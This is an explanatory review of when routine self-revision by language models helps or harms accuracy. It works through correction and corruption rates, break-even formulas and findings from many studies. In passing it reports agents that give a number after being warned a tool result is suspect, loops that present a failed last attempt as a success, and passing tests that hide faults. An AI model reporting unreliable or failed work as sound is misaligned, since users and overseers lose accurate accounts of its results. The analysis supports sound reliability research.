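# Self-correction in AI systems when no error has been observed: what routine checking gains and what it breaks

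## What does it mean for an AI system to correct itself when nothing looks wrong?

Self-correction means an AI system examining its own output and changing it. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which can reread and revise their own text. In a self-correction loop, a system produces an output, checks it, may revise it, and decides whether to repeat the process. Some loops start only when a test fails or a user complains, while others run routinely on every output. A routine loop can catch errors that nobody noticed, but it also has to process all the output that was already fine.

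*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an exchange in which a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one after being told to check it. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5.00. The model calculated a cost of $2.50 a day and correctly answered $75. The researchers' software then sent a stock message telling it to review the answer and find problems with it. The model correctly stated that a pack lasts two days, but then multiplied the daily cost by 15, the number of packs, instead of 30, the number of days. It apologised and changed its answer to $37.50.

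The same stock messages sometimes helped. On a problem about party gift bags, the model first subtracted the absent guests twice and got $18, but on review it found the mistake and corrected the answer to $24. On a problem about sheep, it reviewed its correct total of 260 and kept it. A revision can therefore keep a right answer (the sheep), spoil a right answer (the yogurts), repair a wrong answer (the gift bags) or leave a wrong answer wrong. The correction rate is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and the corruption rate is the share of right answers that it spoils.

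In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted these outcomes for openly downloadable models. Two of those counts follow, one from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and one from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about short passages).

| Model and test | Right stays right | Right becomes wrong | Wrong becomes right | Wrong stays wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 186 | 44 | 381 | 708 |
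| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 2,762 | 159 | 122 | 227 |

In both rows, revision corrected 35% of the wrong answers. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 25.5 percentage points, even though revision made 19% of its right answers wrong, because so many of its initial answers were wrong. The larger model's accuracy fell by about one point because it started with 2,921 right answers and only 349 wrong ones.

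Accuracy before and after revision does not show how many answers the revision fixed and how many it broke. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that this drop is consistent with anything from eight answers broken and none fixed to 17 broken and nine fixed. Reitich also cautions against reading the two rates as fixed traits of a model, because they belong to a particular combination of model, instruction, inputs and tasks. Newer models still both fix and break answers. In *SIRIS* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when simulator errors matter to a research decision, review fixed 31 choices and broke 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but fixed 17 and broke 15 for GPT-5.6 Terra.

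### The parts of the loop

A self-correction loop needs a producer to make the output, a checker to look for faults, a reviser to make changes, an acceptance rule to decide which version to keep, and a stopping rule to decide when to quit. Designers name and divide these parts differently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds a store of what the loop has already tried and an "escalator" for cases the loop cannot settle. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model fills nearly every role. It writes a draft, writes feedback on it and rewrites it, repeating until the feedback contains no further changes or it has completed four rounds, and the last draft is the output.

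Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, keep the parts further apart. Their system writes proofs for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and it works like this:

- A solver writes a proof.
- The model reviews the proof and tries to improve it, whatever state it is in. One attempt nearly always used up the thinking budget of Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the three models they used, so this step mainly buys more thinking.
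- A verifier, under orders to find faults and not to fix them, writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in the justification.
- An optional review of the report deletes complaints that are not real faults.
- The model revises the proof in light of the report, and the new proof goes back to the verifier.
- The system accepts a proof only after it passes verification five times.

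*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), which reran this system, reports that it works for at most 30 rounds and abandons a run after ten failed verifications in a row. With each of three leading models, the system solved five of the six problems from 2025, while picking the best of 32 single attempts scored between 21.4% and 38.1%. Some of that gain may come from the extra room to think rather than from the checking. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a similar division into generator, verifier and reviser in Aletheia, a research mathematics agent that runs on a version of Google's Gemini Deep Think.

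The loop exists to fix the producer's errors, but its other parts can add errors of their own, starting with the checker, which can miss a fault or raise a false alarm. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) measured both mistakes in a coding agent that writes its own unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves as it should). On a set of Python exercises called MBPP, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and 59% of the programs that failed them were right. The agent scored 77.1% on that set, against 80.1% for plain GPT-4.

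A reviser can fail even when the checker is perfect. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told five models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong. Each question had four options, and most of the models corrected fewer answers than the third they would have got right by guessing among the remaining three.

The simplest faulty acceptance rule is to always keep the newest version, which lets through every answer that a revision made worse. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) describes a subtler weakness in stricter rules that rely on a verifier. A verifier may be reliable on any single proposal, but in a loop the producer adapts to its past verdicts and can end up searching for proposals that the verifier wrongly accepts. False acceptances then accumulate over the rounds.

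The stopping rule can end self-correction too early, as when Reflexion submitted a wrong program because it had passed Reflexion's own tests. The rule can also fail to stop the process. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, found bug-fixing loops that repeatedly added and removed the same changes. A common defence is to cap the number of attempts. One agent design in *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) allows five by default and then requires the agent to report the task as incomplete, so that it does not present its last attempt as a success.

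A loop can change an answer, such as Terry's $75, or a chain of reasoning that the model is still working through. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the latter generation-time correction. A loop can also change a program, as when Wang-Lin and colleagues' loops search code for bugs, patch it and search again. It can change a stored memory. Reflexion, for example, writes notes on its failures and reads them before the next attempt, so a mistaken note can mislead later attempts. Finally, a loop can change the model's weights, the numbers set by training, which can affect everything the model produces afterwards.

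### Checking every time and changing every time

Routine self-correction can mean two different designs. In triggered correction, the system may check every output, but it changes an output only when the check finds a fault. In unconditional revision, the system revises every output, whether or not a check has found a fault. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) describes triggered correction in a business agent. The agent carries out an action, observes the result by a different route from the one that produced it, compares the observation with the instruction, and issues a fix only if they disagree. Otherwise, it commits the result and moves on.

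Shinn and colleagues in effect compared the two designs on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust. GPT-4 alone solved 60%. The full system, which stopped once its tests passed, solved 68%. Without the tests, the agent could not tell when a program was finished, so it kept editing in every round and solved 52%. That is four fewer problems than GPT-4 solved alone, too small a difference to settle much. But the researchers' explanation, that the agent made harmful edits to programs that were already right, fits the yogurt case well.

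In practice the designs can behave alike, because how often a triggered loop revises depends on its checker. Wang-Lin and colleagues found that models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and a loop that patches on every such report behaves much like unconditional revision. A triggered loop can also do no harm but fix nothing. In one of Zhang's runs, a small model called OLMo-3-7B had to choose whether to keep or change each of its arithmetic answers, and the rule kept the original whenever the model gave no clear verdict. The model had 533 correct answers both before and after, and no answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

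Wording also matters, because a request for a check can presume that there are problems to find, as "Find problems with your answer" does. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case from the word game Codenames. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, changed its initial clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result. The other four models in the study all improved on the same game, so the behavior seems specific to that pairing of model and task. Huang and Yang's pipeline combines one unconditional pass at the start with triggered correction after that.

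### What "no observed anomaly" can mean

A quiet system may have no fault. The yogurt answer was in this state, and the best possible revision of it was none.

A check that finds nothing wrong may have missed a fault. When Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT review its own arithmetic, its feedback was "everything looks good" 94% of the time. Its first answers were right about 75% of the time, so even if every complaint it made was justified, at least three quarters of its wrong answers must have passed review. Models may miss errors partly because the work is their own. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites a study by Tsui of 14 open models, which failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's. The average rate of this "blind spot" was 64.5%.

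An error may also go unobserved because nobody looked in the right place. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 recorded runs of coding agents on security-focused tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures, faults that passing unit tests concealed. The tests checked whether the code worked, and no other check covered security. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes a similar gap in the infrastructure that serves language models, where engineers have long-standing conventions for monitoring whether a server responds but none for whether the content of the conversation is still sound.

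The system cannot tell these cases apart, but they call for different responses: leaving the output alone, getting a better check, or starting to check. Revising every output assumes that the check was always inadequate or missing. That can be reasonable when the original outputs are usually wrong, and a poor choice when most are right.

### With and without outside evidence

In intrinsic self-correction, a model revises its output using only the information it had when it wrote the first version. External feedback is information about correctness from outside the model, such as a failing test, a calculator result, a search result or a person's objection. Researchers were slow to distinguish the two.

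*Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* both appeared in March 2023 and raised hopes for self-correction. *Self-Refine* (Madaan et al.) reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks. The agent in *Reflexion* (Shinn et al.) completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation and scored 91% on HumanEval, a standard coding test, where GPT-4 alone scored 80%. In *Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, an article in Communications of the ACM, Liangming Pan of the University of Arizona recalls that many people then believed models could fix their own mistakes unaided.

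The original papers already contained reasons for doubt. Madaan and colleagues reported large gains on tasks like making dialogue more engaging, but gains of at most 0.2 points on arithmetic. The arithmetic gain rose above five points when an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong. Shinn and colleagues told their question-answering agent after every attempt whether its answer matched the correct one. Huang and colleagues pointed out that earlier experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, which guarantees that a right answer never gets revised. When they took the answers away, the gains vanished. They also found that one of Madaan and colleagues' tasks required the model to use every word on a list, but the first instruction had not clearly said so. With that instruction added, the first draft beat the published corrected version, and revising it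 made it worse.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field up to May 2024 and found no convincing case of a model correcting itself on general tasks through prompting alone. Self-correction worked well where reliable external feedback was available. They made an exception for tasks where checking is unusually easy, and Stav and colleagues have since reported steady gains on logic puzzles of that sort without external feedback.

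### Why run such a loop at all

Many faults never show themselves, so a designer who tries to limit the damage from revision by waiting for a visible fault will miss them. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) gives an example from an online search service that filters by job seniority and company size. A query for vice-presidents, spelled "vp", at firms with "51,200" employees (the service's way of writing 51 to 200) returned 28,417 results. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, exactly as many as leaving out company size, which suggests that the service ignored the filter. All four replies carried the code for success, so an AI agent reading any one of them would have seen no error.

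*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records silent failures in a personal-assistant system with 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Over eight weeks, people caught roughly 70% of these failures by looking at the output and noticing something off, while the automated checks mostly passed. This is one author's account of one system, and the percentage may not hold for others.

These cases are a good argument for routine checking, but a much weaker one for routine rewriting, and weaker still for intrinsic rewriting. An agent would not learn by rereading its answer about vice-presidents that the service had ignored half the question. It would have to run the query again without the filter and compare the counts. Even then, it needs permission to act on what it finds. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) reports that agents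 tended to give a number even after a warning that a tool's result was suspect. A short instruction allowing them to answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

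## When does a second pass gain more than it loses?

The net effect of a second pass depends on three numbers: the share of answers that were right to begin with (p), the correction rate (c) and the corruption rate (γ, the Greek letter gamma). The correction rate applies to the share 1 − p that started out wrong, and the corruption rate to the share p that started out right. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

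Reitich calls this an accounting identity, meaning it holds by definition for any set of answers graded both before and after revision. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies the rates measured on one set of answers to another set.

### The break-even point

The second pass pays off when (1 − p)c is greater than pγ. Dividing both sides by 1 − p gives the correction rate it needs:

c > γ × p/(1 − p)

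The multiplier p/(1 − p) is the number of right answers for every wrong one. At 75% accuracy the multiplier is 3, so each percentage point in the corruption rate takes three points in the correction rate to offset. At 95% it takes 19 points, so even correcting every wrong answer would not offset a corruption rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%. For GPT-4 in Huang and colleagues' test, the multiplier was 21.

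| Initial accuracy | Right answers per wrong answer | Correction rate needed if γ = 5% | Highest γ that perfect correction could offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 15% | 33% |
| 90% | 9 | 45% | 11% |
| 95% | 19 | 95% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 | impossible | 1.0% |

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers and makes 5% of right ones wrong. If a model initially gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, revision fixes 120 of its 400 wrong answers and makes 30 of its right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 60% to 69%. If the model initially gets 900 right, revision fixes only 30 of its 100 wrong answers and makes 45 of its right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

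The rates are the same in both cases, so a revision method that did well on a weak model may do harm on a strong one without behaving any differently. Likewise, if a product's owner upgrades the underlying model but leaves the revision step unchanged, a step that used to help can start to do harm.

### What happened when two models swapped roles

Reitich measured both rates on 500 nested arithmetic problems, using two open-weight models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral. Each model answered every problem alone, then again with the other model's worked solution in the prompt. This tests outside advice rather than self-review, but the gains and losses are counted the same way.

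| Arrangement | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 given Mistral's solutions | 32 of 81 | 114 of 419 | 83.8% | 67.4% |
| Mistral given Llama 3.2's solutions | 263 of 327 | 10 of 173 | 34.6% | 85.2% |

When Llama 3.2 received Mistral's solutions, it lost 114 correct answers, more than the 81 wrong answers it could have corrected. Its high initial accuracy explains only part of this, because swapping the roles also changed the correction and corruption rates. Llama corrected 40% of its wrong answers and corrupted 27% of its right ones, while Mistral, advised by Llama, corrected 80% and corrupted 6%. At Llama's initial accuracy of 83.8%, Mistral's rates would have produced a gain of about eight points. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal here, as one would expect given that Mistral got only a third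 of the problems right on its own.

Reitich also tested how extra material affects programs that already work. Llama 3.2 wrote programs for 960 short Python tasks, and 357 passed their tests. When asked to revise those 357, Llama broke 28. It broke 100 when the prompt also contained material that Mistral had written for the task. Of the affected programs, 83 failed only with the added material and 11 only without it, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

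The experiment left out the other 603 programs, which had failed from the start, so it cannot show whether the extra material helped overall. By the identity, revision with Mistral's material would have to repair more than 100 of the 603, about one in six, for a net gain. Revision without it would have to repair more than 28.

### Repeating the pass

A second round of revision begins at the accuracy that the first round left behind. The right answers after any round are those that were right and survived, plus those that were wrong and got repaired:

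next p = p(1 − γ) + (1 − p)c = c + (1 − c − γ)p

If the rates stay the same, accuracy stops moving once repairs equal losses, that is, when (1 − p)c = pγ. Solving for p gives the limit:

p = c/(c + γ)

With c = 0.30 and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.30/0.35, or about 85.7%. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by 1 − c − γ, which is 0.65 here.

| Rounds of revision | Model starting at 60% | Model starting at 90% |
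|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| 2 | 74.9% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 78.7% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Limit | 85.7% | 85.7% |

The loop pulls the weak model up and the strong model down towards the same level, c/(c + γ). The condition for a single pass to help rearranges to p < c/(c + γ), so one round of revision helps exactly when the model starts below that level. Liu and Meng derive the same condition in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* and use it as a stopping rule.

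Individual answers keep changing after accuracy has settled. At 85.7% accuracy, each further round corrects about 43 answers in every 1,000 and spoils about 43 others. Stopping the loop a round earlier or later can therefore change the answer a user gets, but it doesn't change the chance that the answer is right.

If revision never makes a right answer wrong, γ is zero and the limit is 100%. With the same 30% correction rate, the weaker model's accuracy would then rise from 60% to about 93% in five rounds, compared with 83% when each round also makes 5% of right answers wrong.

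### Giving each question its own rates

A single pair of rates treats all questions alike, although some are easier to repair than others. In *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give each question its own chance of ending up right if the previous answer was right (1 − γ in the notation used here) and another if it was wrong (c). The algebra above then gives each question its own limit. The researchers justify keeping the two chances fixed by showing the model only its latest answer in each round, so that earlier answers cannot influence it.

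To get a curve for a whole dataset, they averaged the rates across questions and assumed the averages also stay fixed. They tested this on eight models and eight datasets, though not on all 64 combinations, by asking each question again for five rounds. They measured the rates in a single round and used them to predict the later rounds, and the predicted curves were close to the actual ones.

Yang and colleagues also gave Llama3-8B sets of starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same level each time. The entirely correct set therefore got worse under review, until it was no more accurate than the set that started entirely wrong.

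The wording of the prompt changed the limit that accuracy approached over repeated rounds. With the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on school arithmetic fell towards a limit below its starting level. The limit is therefore an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model that starts below it. In another test, they simulated a perfect checker that kept every right answer from being changed, and accuracy rose quickly towards 100%.

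Their conclusion that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" seems too strong. They based it on measured limits that were not very high, but the formula gives a low limit only where the rates are poor, and Stav and colleagues found a task where they are excellent. On SAT puzzles, which ask for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a logical formula, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected about 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. Its accuracy rose from 76% to 94% in one pass with no outside feedback. With a corruption rate of zero, the theory allows accuracy to rise further.

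### Do strong and weak models share the same rates?

In Yang and colleagues' experiment, one model converged from different starting answers. Two different models might not reach the same accuracy, since they may correct wrong answers and spoil right ones at different rates.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) compared how often three older models corrected their own errors on 500 of the harder school arithmetic problems. DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest, got 94% right and corrected five of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 (27%), and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 43 of 148 (29%). Li suggests that strong models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation slips, which a careful reread can catch, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's errors more often came from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly about it.

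The evidence for this is thin. DeepSeek made so few errors that its true correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, a range that includes the other two models' rates. The models also classified their own errors, and a model that misreads a problem may well misread its mistake too.

If Li is right, strong models have a higher break-even requirement and are less able to meet it. Li tested revision only on wrong answers, so we can't compare how often the models spoil right ones, but we can use the identity to calculate how many each could have spoiled and still broken even. Spoiling five of DeepSeek's 470 right answers, about 1%, would have cancelled out its repairs. For GPT-3.5, it would have taken 45 of 332, or 14%.

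### How task, prompt and inputs change the rates

How often a second pass repairs wrong answers and spoils right ones can depend heavily on the task. In Stav and colleagues' tests, Mistral Large repaired about half of its wrong answers to SAT puzzles and spoiled 6% of its right ones. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems, it repaired 10% and spoiled 63%. Accuracy on the exam still rose from 9.5% to 12.5% because the model had few right answers to lose, though the rise was too small to rule out chance. If those rates held over further rounds, accuracy would level off at about 89% on the puzzles and 14% on the exam.

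The wording of the revision prompt also affects the balance between repaired and spoiled answers. Zhang gave 11 models five revision prompts for the same initial answers to yes-or-no questions, ranging from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to switch. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Pushing harder for a switch corrected more wrong answers but spoiled even more correct ones.

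Even the order in which a model sees the same material can matter. Reitich had one model choose among four candidate answers to each of 200 arithmetic problems, with the original answer listed first. It kept the original 79% of the time, but only 28% of the time after Reitich shuffled the candidates, so the original had been benefiting from its place at the top of the list. The estimated correction rate rose from 26% to 35%, and the corruption rate rose from under 2% to 8%. Overall, the model got just five fewer questions right, because gains on some problems partly offset losses on others. Accuracy rose from 46% to 64% on the 28 problems where the original was wrong and a right alternative was available. It fell from 72% to 59% on the 81 problems where the candidates differed but none improved on the original.

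### Do the rates hold from round to round?

Yang and colleagues report that the average rates stayed nearly constant over several rounds for Llama3-8B, the only model for which they show this. Their question-by-question theory gives a reason to expect the rates to change. For example, if half of 100 wrong answers are easy to repair, with an 80% chance per round, and half are stubborn, with a 10% chance, the first round repairs 45. Ten easy errors and 45 stubborn ones remain, so the next round repairs only about 23% of what is left. The average correction rate falls by about half, even though the model's chance of repairing each answer hasn't changed.

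Diminishing gains alone do not show that this is happening, because even a constant correction rate produces smaller gains each round as fewer errors remain. The share of remaining failures that each round fixes is a better measure. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), agents working on image tasks had succeeded on about 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. The second attempt therefore fixed about 21% of the remaining failures, the third about 17%, and the last two about 8% each. After the third attempt the agents mostly repeated earlier plans with small changes, so the difficulty of the remaining tasks may not be the whole explanation for the decline.

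Coding shows a similar decline, even when test results guide the repairs. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, found that most of the models they tested lost 60–80% of their debugging effectiveness within two or three attempts. Among models whose decline fitted an exponential curve reasonably well, effectiveness halved every half an attempt or so for GPT-3.5 Turbo, at one extreme, and every two attempts for Codestral, at the other. These figures probably exaggerate the fall in the correction rate, because the curve starts from the share of problems solved by the first draft, and writing a program is a different task from repairing one that failed. Still, Adnan, Xu and Kuhn (2025), in *Large Language Model Guided Self-Debugging Code Generation*, saw the same pattern and capped their system at five debugging attempts.

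Those coding loops leave a program alone once it passes, so by their own measure another attempt can't do any harm. When a loop can also spoil right answers, the losses may continue as the gains shrink. *FormalRx* (2026) counted both in a system that translates mathematics into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Over three rounds, the system repaired four, six and three translations, and it spoiled two in every round. With a different checker, LeanScorer, the first round repaired none and spoiled five. These numbers are tiny, but the losses had the same cause with both checkers. They flagged translations that were already right, and the loop then rewrote them.

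In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the first of up to three correction rounds brought most of the improvement. When the new answer always replaced the old one, Qwen3-4B improved through all three rounds, while Qwen3-8B peaked after two and then declined slightly. If each round corrected wrong answers and broke right ones at fixed rates, accuracy would normally approach its limit from one side without peaking. Either the rates changed for Qwen3-8B or the decline was noise.

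Later rounds of revision can also gain more than the first. *GameAnything* (2026) tests coding agents on building playable game worlds, with a critic giving feedback after each round. Qwen3.8-Flash improved by only 0.8 points after one round, which could easily be chance, but by 14.8 points after three. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's gain rose from 1.1 points to 7.6. Stopping after the first round would have missed most of the improvement in both models. These are graded scores rather than counts of right and wrong answers, so the identity does not apply to them directly.

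### When average rates mispredict

Average rates can give wrong predictions when the mix of questions changes, even if the rates for each kind of question stay the same. Reitich's arithmetic problems had five depths, defined by the number of layers of operations. Reitich estimated the rates on two batches of problems and used them to predict Mistral's accuracy on a third batch after it had seen Llama's solutions. When the third batch had the same mix of depths, predictions from a single pair of average rates were off by less than one percentage point. When Reitich reweighted the batch so that only one depth counted, predictions from the same rates were off by seven points on average. Using separate rates for each depth roughly halved that error.

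The accurate first prediction was partly luck, because overestimates at some depths had cancelled underestimates at others. A company that measures its revision step on a public benchmark could have the same problem if its customers' questions are harder than the benchmark's. Sorting the questions by depth first would help, but real questions are not labeled by depth. Reitich tried six visible features of school arithmetic problems, including length and number of sentences, but they only weakly separated good candidates for revision from bad ones.

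The prediction errors can carry over when a system chains several steps. In another of Reitich's tests, Mistral answered after seeing Llama's solutions, and a third model, Qwen 2.5, then checked and fixed Mistral's answers. For pairs of linear equations, the final accuracy predicted by combining the average rates for the two steps was off by 12 points. Using rates measured only on those equations reduced the error to under two points.

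### Pricing harm and computing cost

The break-even condition treats a spoiled answer as exactly as bad as a repaired one is good, and it treats the extra pass as free. Zhang gives a formula that drops both assumptions. For a system that revises every answer, it comes to:

value of revising = (1 − p)c − λpγ − ηr

Here λ (lambda) is the number of wrong answers a second pass must fix to make up for breaking one correct answer, r is the amount of extra computation, and η (eta) is how much each unit of that computation counts against the second pass. A λ above 1 makes sense when people already rely on the original answer, such as a working program.

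At the earlier rates, where a second pass fixes 30% of wrong answers and spoils 5% of right ones, a model that starts at 80% accuracy gains two points. If each spoiled answer counts double, the same pass loses two points. The break-even accuracy falls from 85.7% to 75%, because weighting spoiled answers by λ changes γ to λγ in the limit formula.

Each right answer gained also takes more computing as the starting accuracy rises. In the worked example, 1,000 revisions gain 90 right answers at 60% accuracy, or one for every 11 revisions, but only 20 at 80%, or one for every 50. Zhang's experiments set λ to 1 and η to zero, so they do not show which policy would do best at other values.

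*GameAnything* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 59.1 after three rounds of refinement, at $1.72 per task. That nearly matched a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which scored 59.2 without refinement at $1.84. Refinement helped Qwen3.8-Flash a lot but was poor value. After three rounds it scored 50.0 at $1.90 per task, while DeepSeek scored 51.4 without refinement at $0.26.

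## Does asking a model to check its answer make the answer more accurate?

Asking a model to check its own answer, without new evidence or special training, raises accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. The most reliable gains come on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. On other tasks the results vary, and several of the largest effects probably come more from how the researchers ran the tests than from the model's review.

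### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues used separate prompts to have each model answer a question, review its answer for problems, and answer again using the review. They repeated the last two steps once, so a full run took five calls to the model instead of one. They chose tests on which earlier researchers had reported large gains, including GSM8K and CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

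| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| Llama 2, arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Reviewing its own answers did not raise any model's final accuracy on any test. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 arithmetic questions correctly at first, 183 after one review, and 178 after a second. A single review halved GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions.

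Rewording the review prompt reduced some of the losses but eliminated none. GPT-4 Turbo did best on arithmetic with a prompt that asked it to verify its answer and explain why, finishing one question below its original score. Of the prompts tested, this one lowered Llama 2's accuracy the least on arithmetic in the first round and the most on common sense, where accuracy fell from 64% to 24%.

GPT-4 did improve on arithmetic, to 195 right answers, when the researchers used the answer key to decide when to stop. The model got up to two more tries at each of its nine wrong answers and none at its right ones, so it couldn't spoil any. Reitich points out that the gain must therefore consist of exactly four corrected answers. This method can't be used on a new problem that has no answer key, and there is little need for the model when the answers are already known.

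On multiple-choice questions, using an answer key to tell a model when it is wrong would raise its score even if it learned nothing from its review. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a model that guessed at random among the remaining options would correct half of its wrong answers within two tries. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Its measured accuracy with the key was 89.7%.

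### Was GPT-4's drop real?

As Reitich notes, GPT-4's totals after one review are consistent with any correction rate from 0% to 100%. They do limit the corruption rate to between 4% and 9%.

The missing counts also affect how strong the evidence for a real drop is. If each change was as likely to help as to harm, eight changes would all go the same way only about once in 128 times, so eight broken answers and none fixed would be hard to attribute to chance. At the other extreme, a split at least as uneven as 17 broken and nine fixed would occur about one time in six under the same assumption. GPT-4 also ran with a setting that adds randomness to its output, so some answers might have changed if it had solved the problems again without reviewing anything.

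The 2023 case against self-correction therefore rests more on the whole pattern of results than on GPT-4's loss of eight right answers. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,221 questions in the common-sense test and had about 460 fewer right answers after its first review, a drop too large to be explained by luck.

### Weak first answers and cheaper alternatives

Kamoi and colleagues argue that a fair test of self-correction has to start from the best answer the model could have given with the same information. Otherwise the second pass may only make up for a poor first prompt. Besides Shinn and colleagues' question-answering agent, which relied on the correct answers for its feedback, they faulted three prominent studies:

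- Kim and colleagues, who developed a method called RCI, used the correct answers to leave right responses alone, so their results could not include any spoiled ones.
- Bai and colleagues had a model remove harmful content from its drafts, but their first prompt had not asked for harmless answers.
- Madaan and colleagues gave the model worked examples that did not properly match the task when it wrote its first answer, but suitable ones when it revised.

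A method that fails this test can still be useful. If a review removes harmful content, the final answer is safer regardless of how the first prompt was worded. But the result doesn't show that the model can improve on its best effort, and a better first prompt might achieve the same result with less computation. On Madaan and colleagues' word-list task, a clearer first prompt from Huang and colleagues produced drafts that included 82% of the listed words, while the published revisions included 67%.

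Even if checking improves on the first answer in a fair test, another use of the same extra computing might improve accuracy more. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 solve arithmetic problems and debate their answers for two rounds, which took nine responses per problem. Accuracy rose from 77% for a single answer to 83%. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88%. Much of the apparent benefit of discussion may therefore come from having several attempts to choose from.

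Kamoi and colleagues hold negative results to a similar standard. They want researchers to use strong review prompts before reporting that self-correction fails, and to disclose any tools they left out that a real system would have. Most of the early failures involved simple prompts, so a better review procedure might still have worked.

### Zhang's 82 comparisons

In the broadest test so far, Zhang ran 29 open-weight models on up to three tasks each: BoolQ, GSM8K and Corr2Cause, which asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. The table shows how accuracy changed when the revised answer always replaced the original.

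| Task | Accuracy fell | No change | Accuracy rose | Moved by less than one point | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 20 | 0 | 8 | 18 of 28 | 60.9 points | 1.7 points |
| GSM8K | 10 | 2 | 16 | 17 of 28 | 12.1 points | 25.5 points |
| Corr2Cause | 9 | 3 | 14 | 10 of 26 | 41.2 points | 27.6 points |

Overall, accuracy fell in 39 cases and rose in 38. These counts exaggerate how much revision usually changed accuracy, because the change was smaller than one percentage point in more than half of the 82 cases. On BoolQ, Qwen2-57B got one fewer question right out of 3,270 and Devstral 2, a coding model, got nearly 2,000 fewer right, but both count equally among the 20 falls.

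One of the biggest changes was Devstral 2's drop from 91% to 30% on BoolQ, where every answer is yes or no and random guessing would score about 50%. The model must have reversed many right answers or failed to give usable ones. If it mostly failed to give usable answers, the problem was with following format instructions rather than with judgment.

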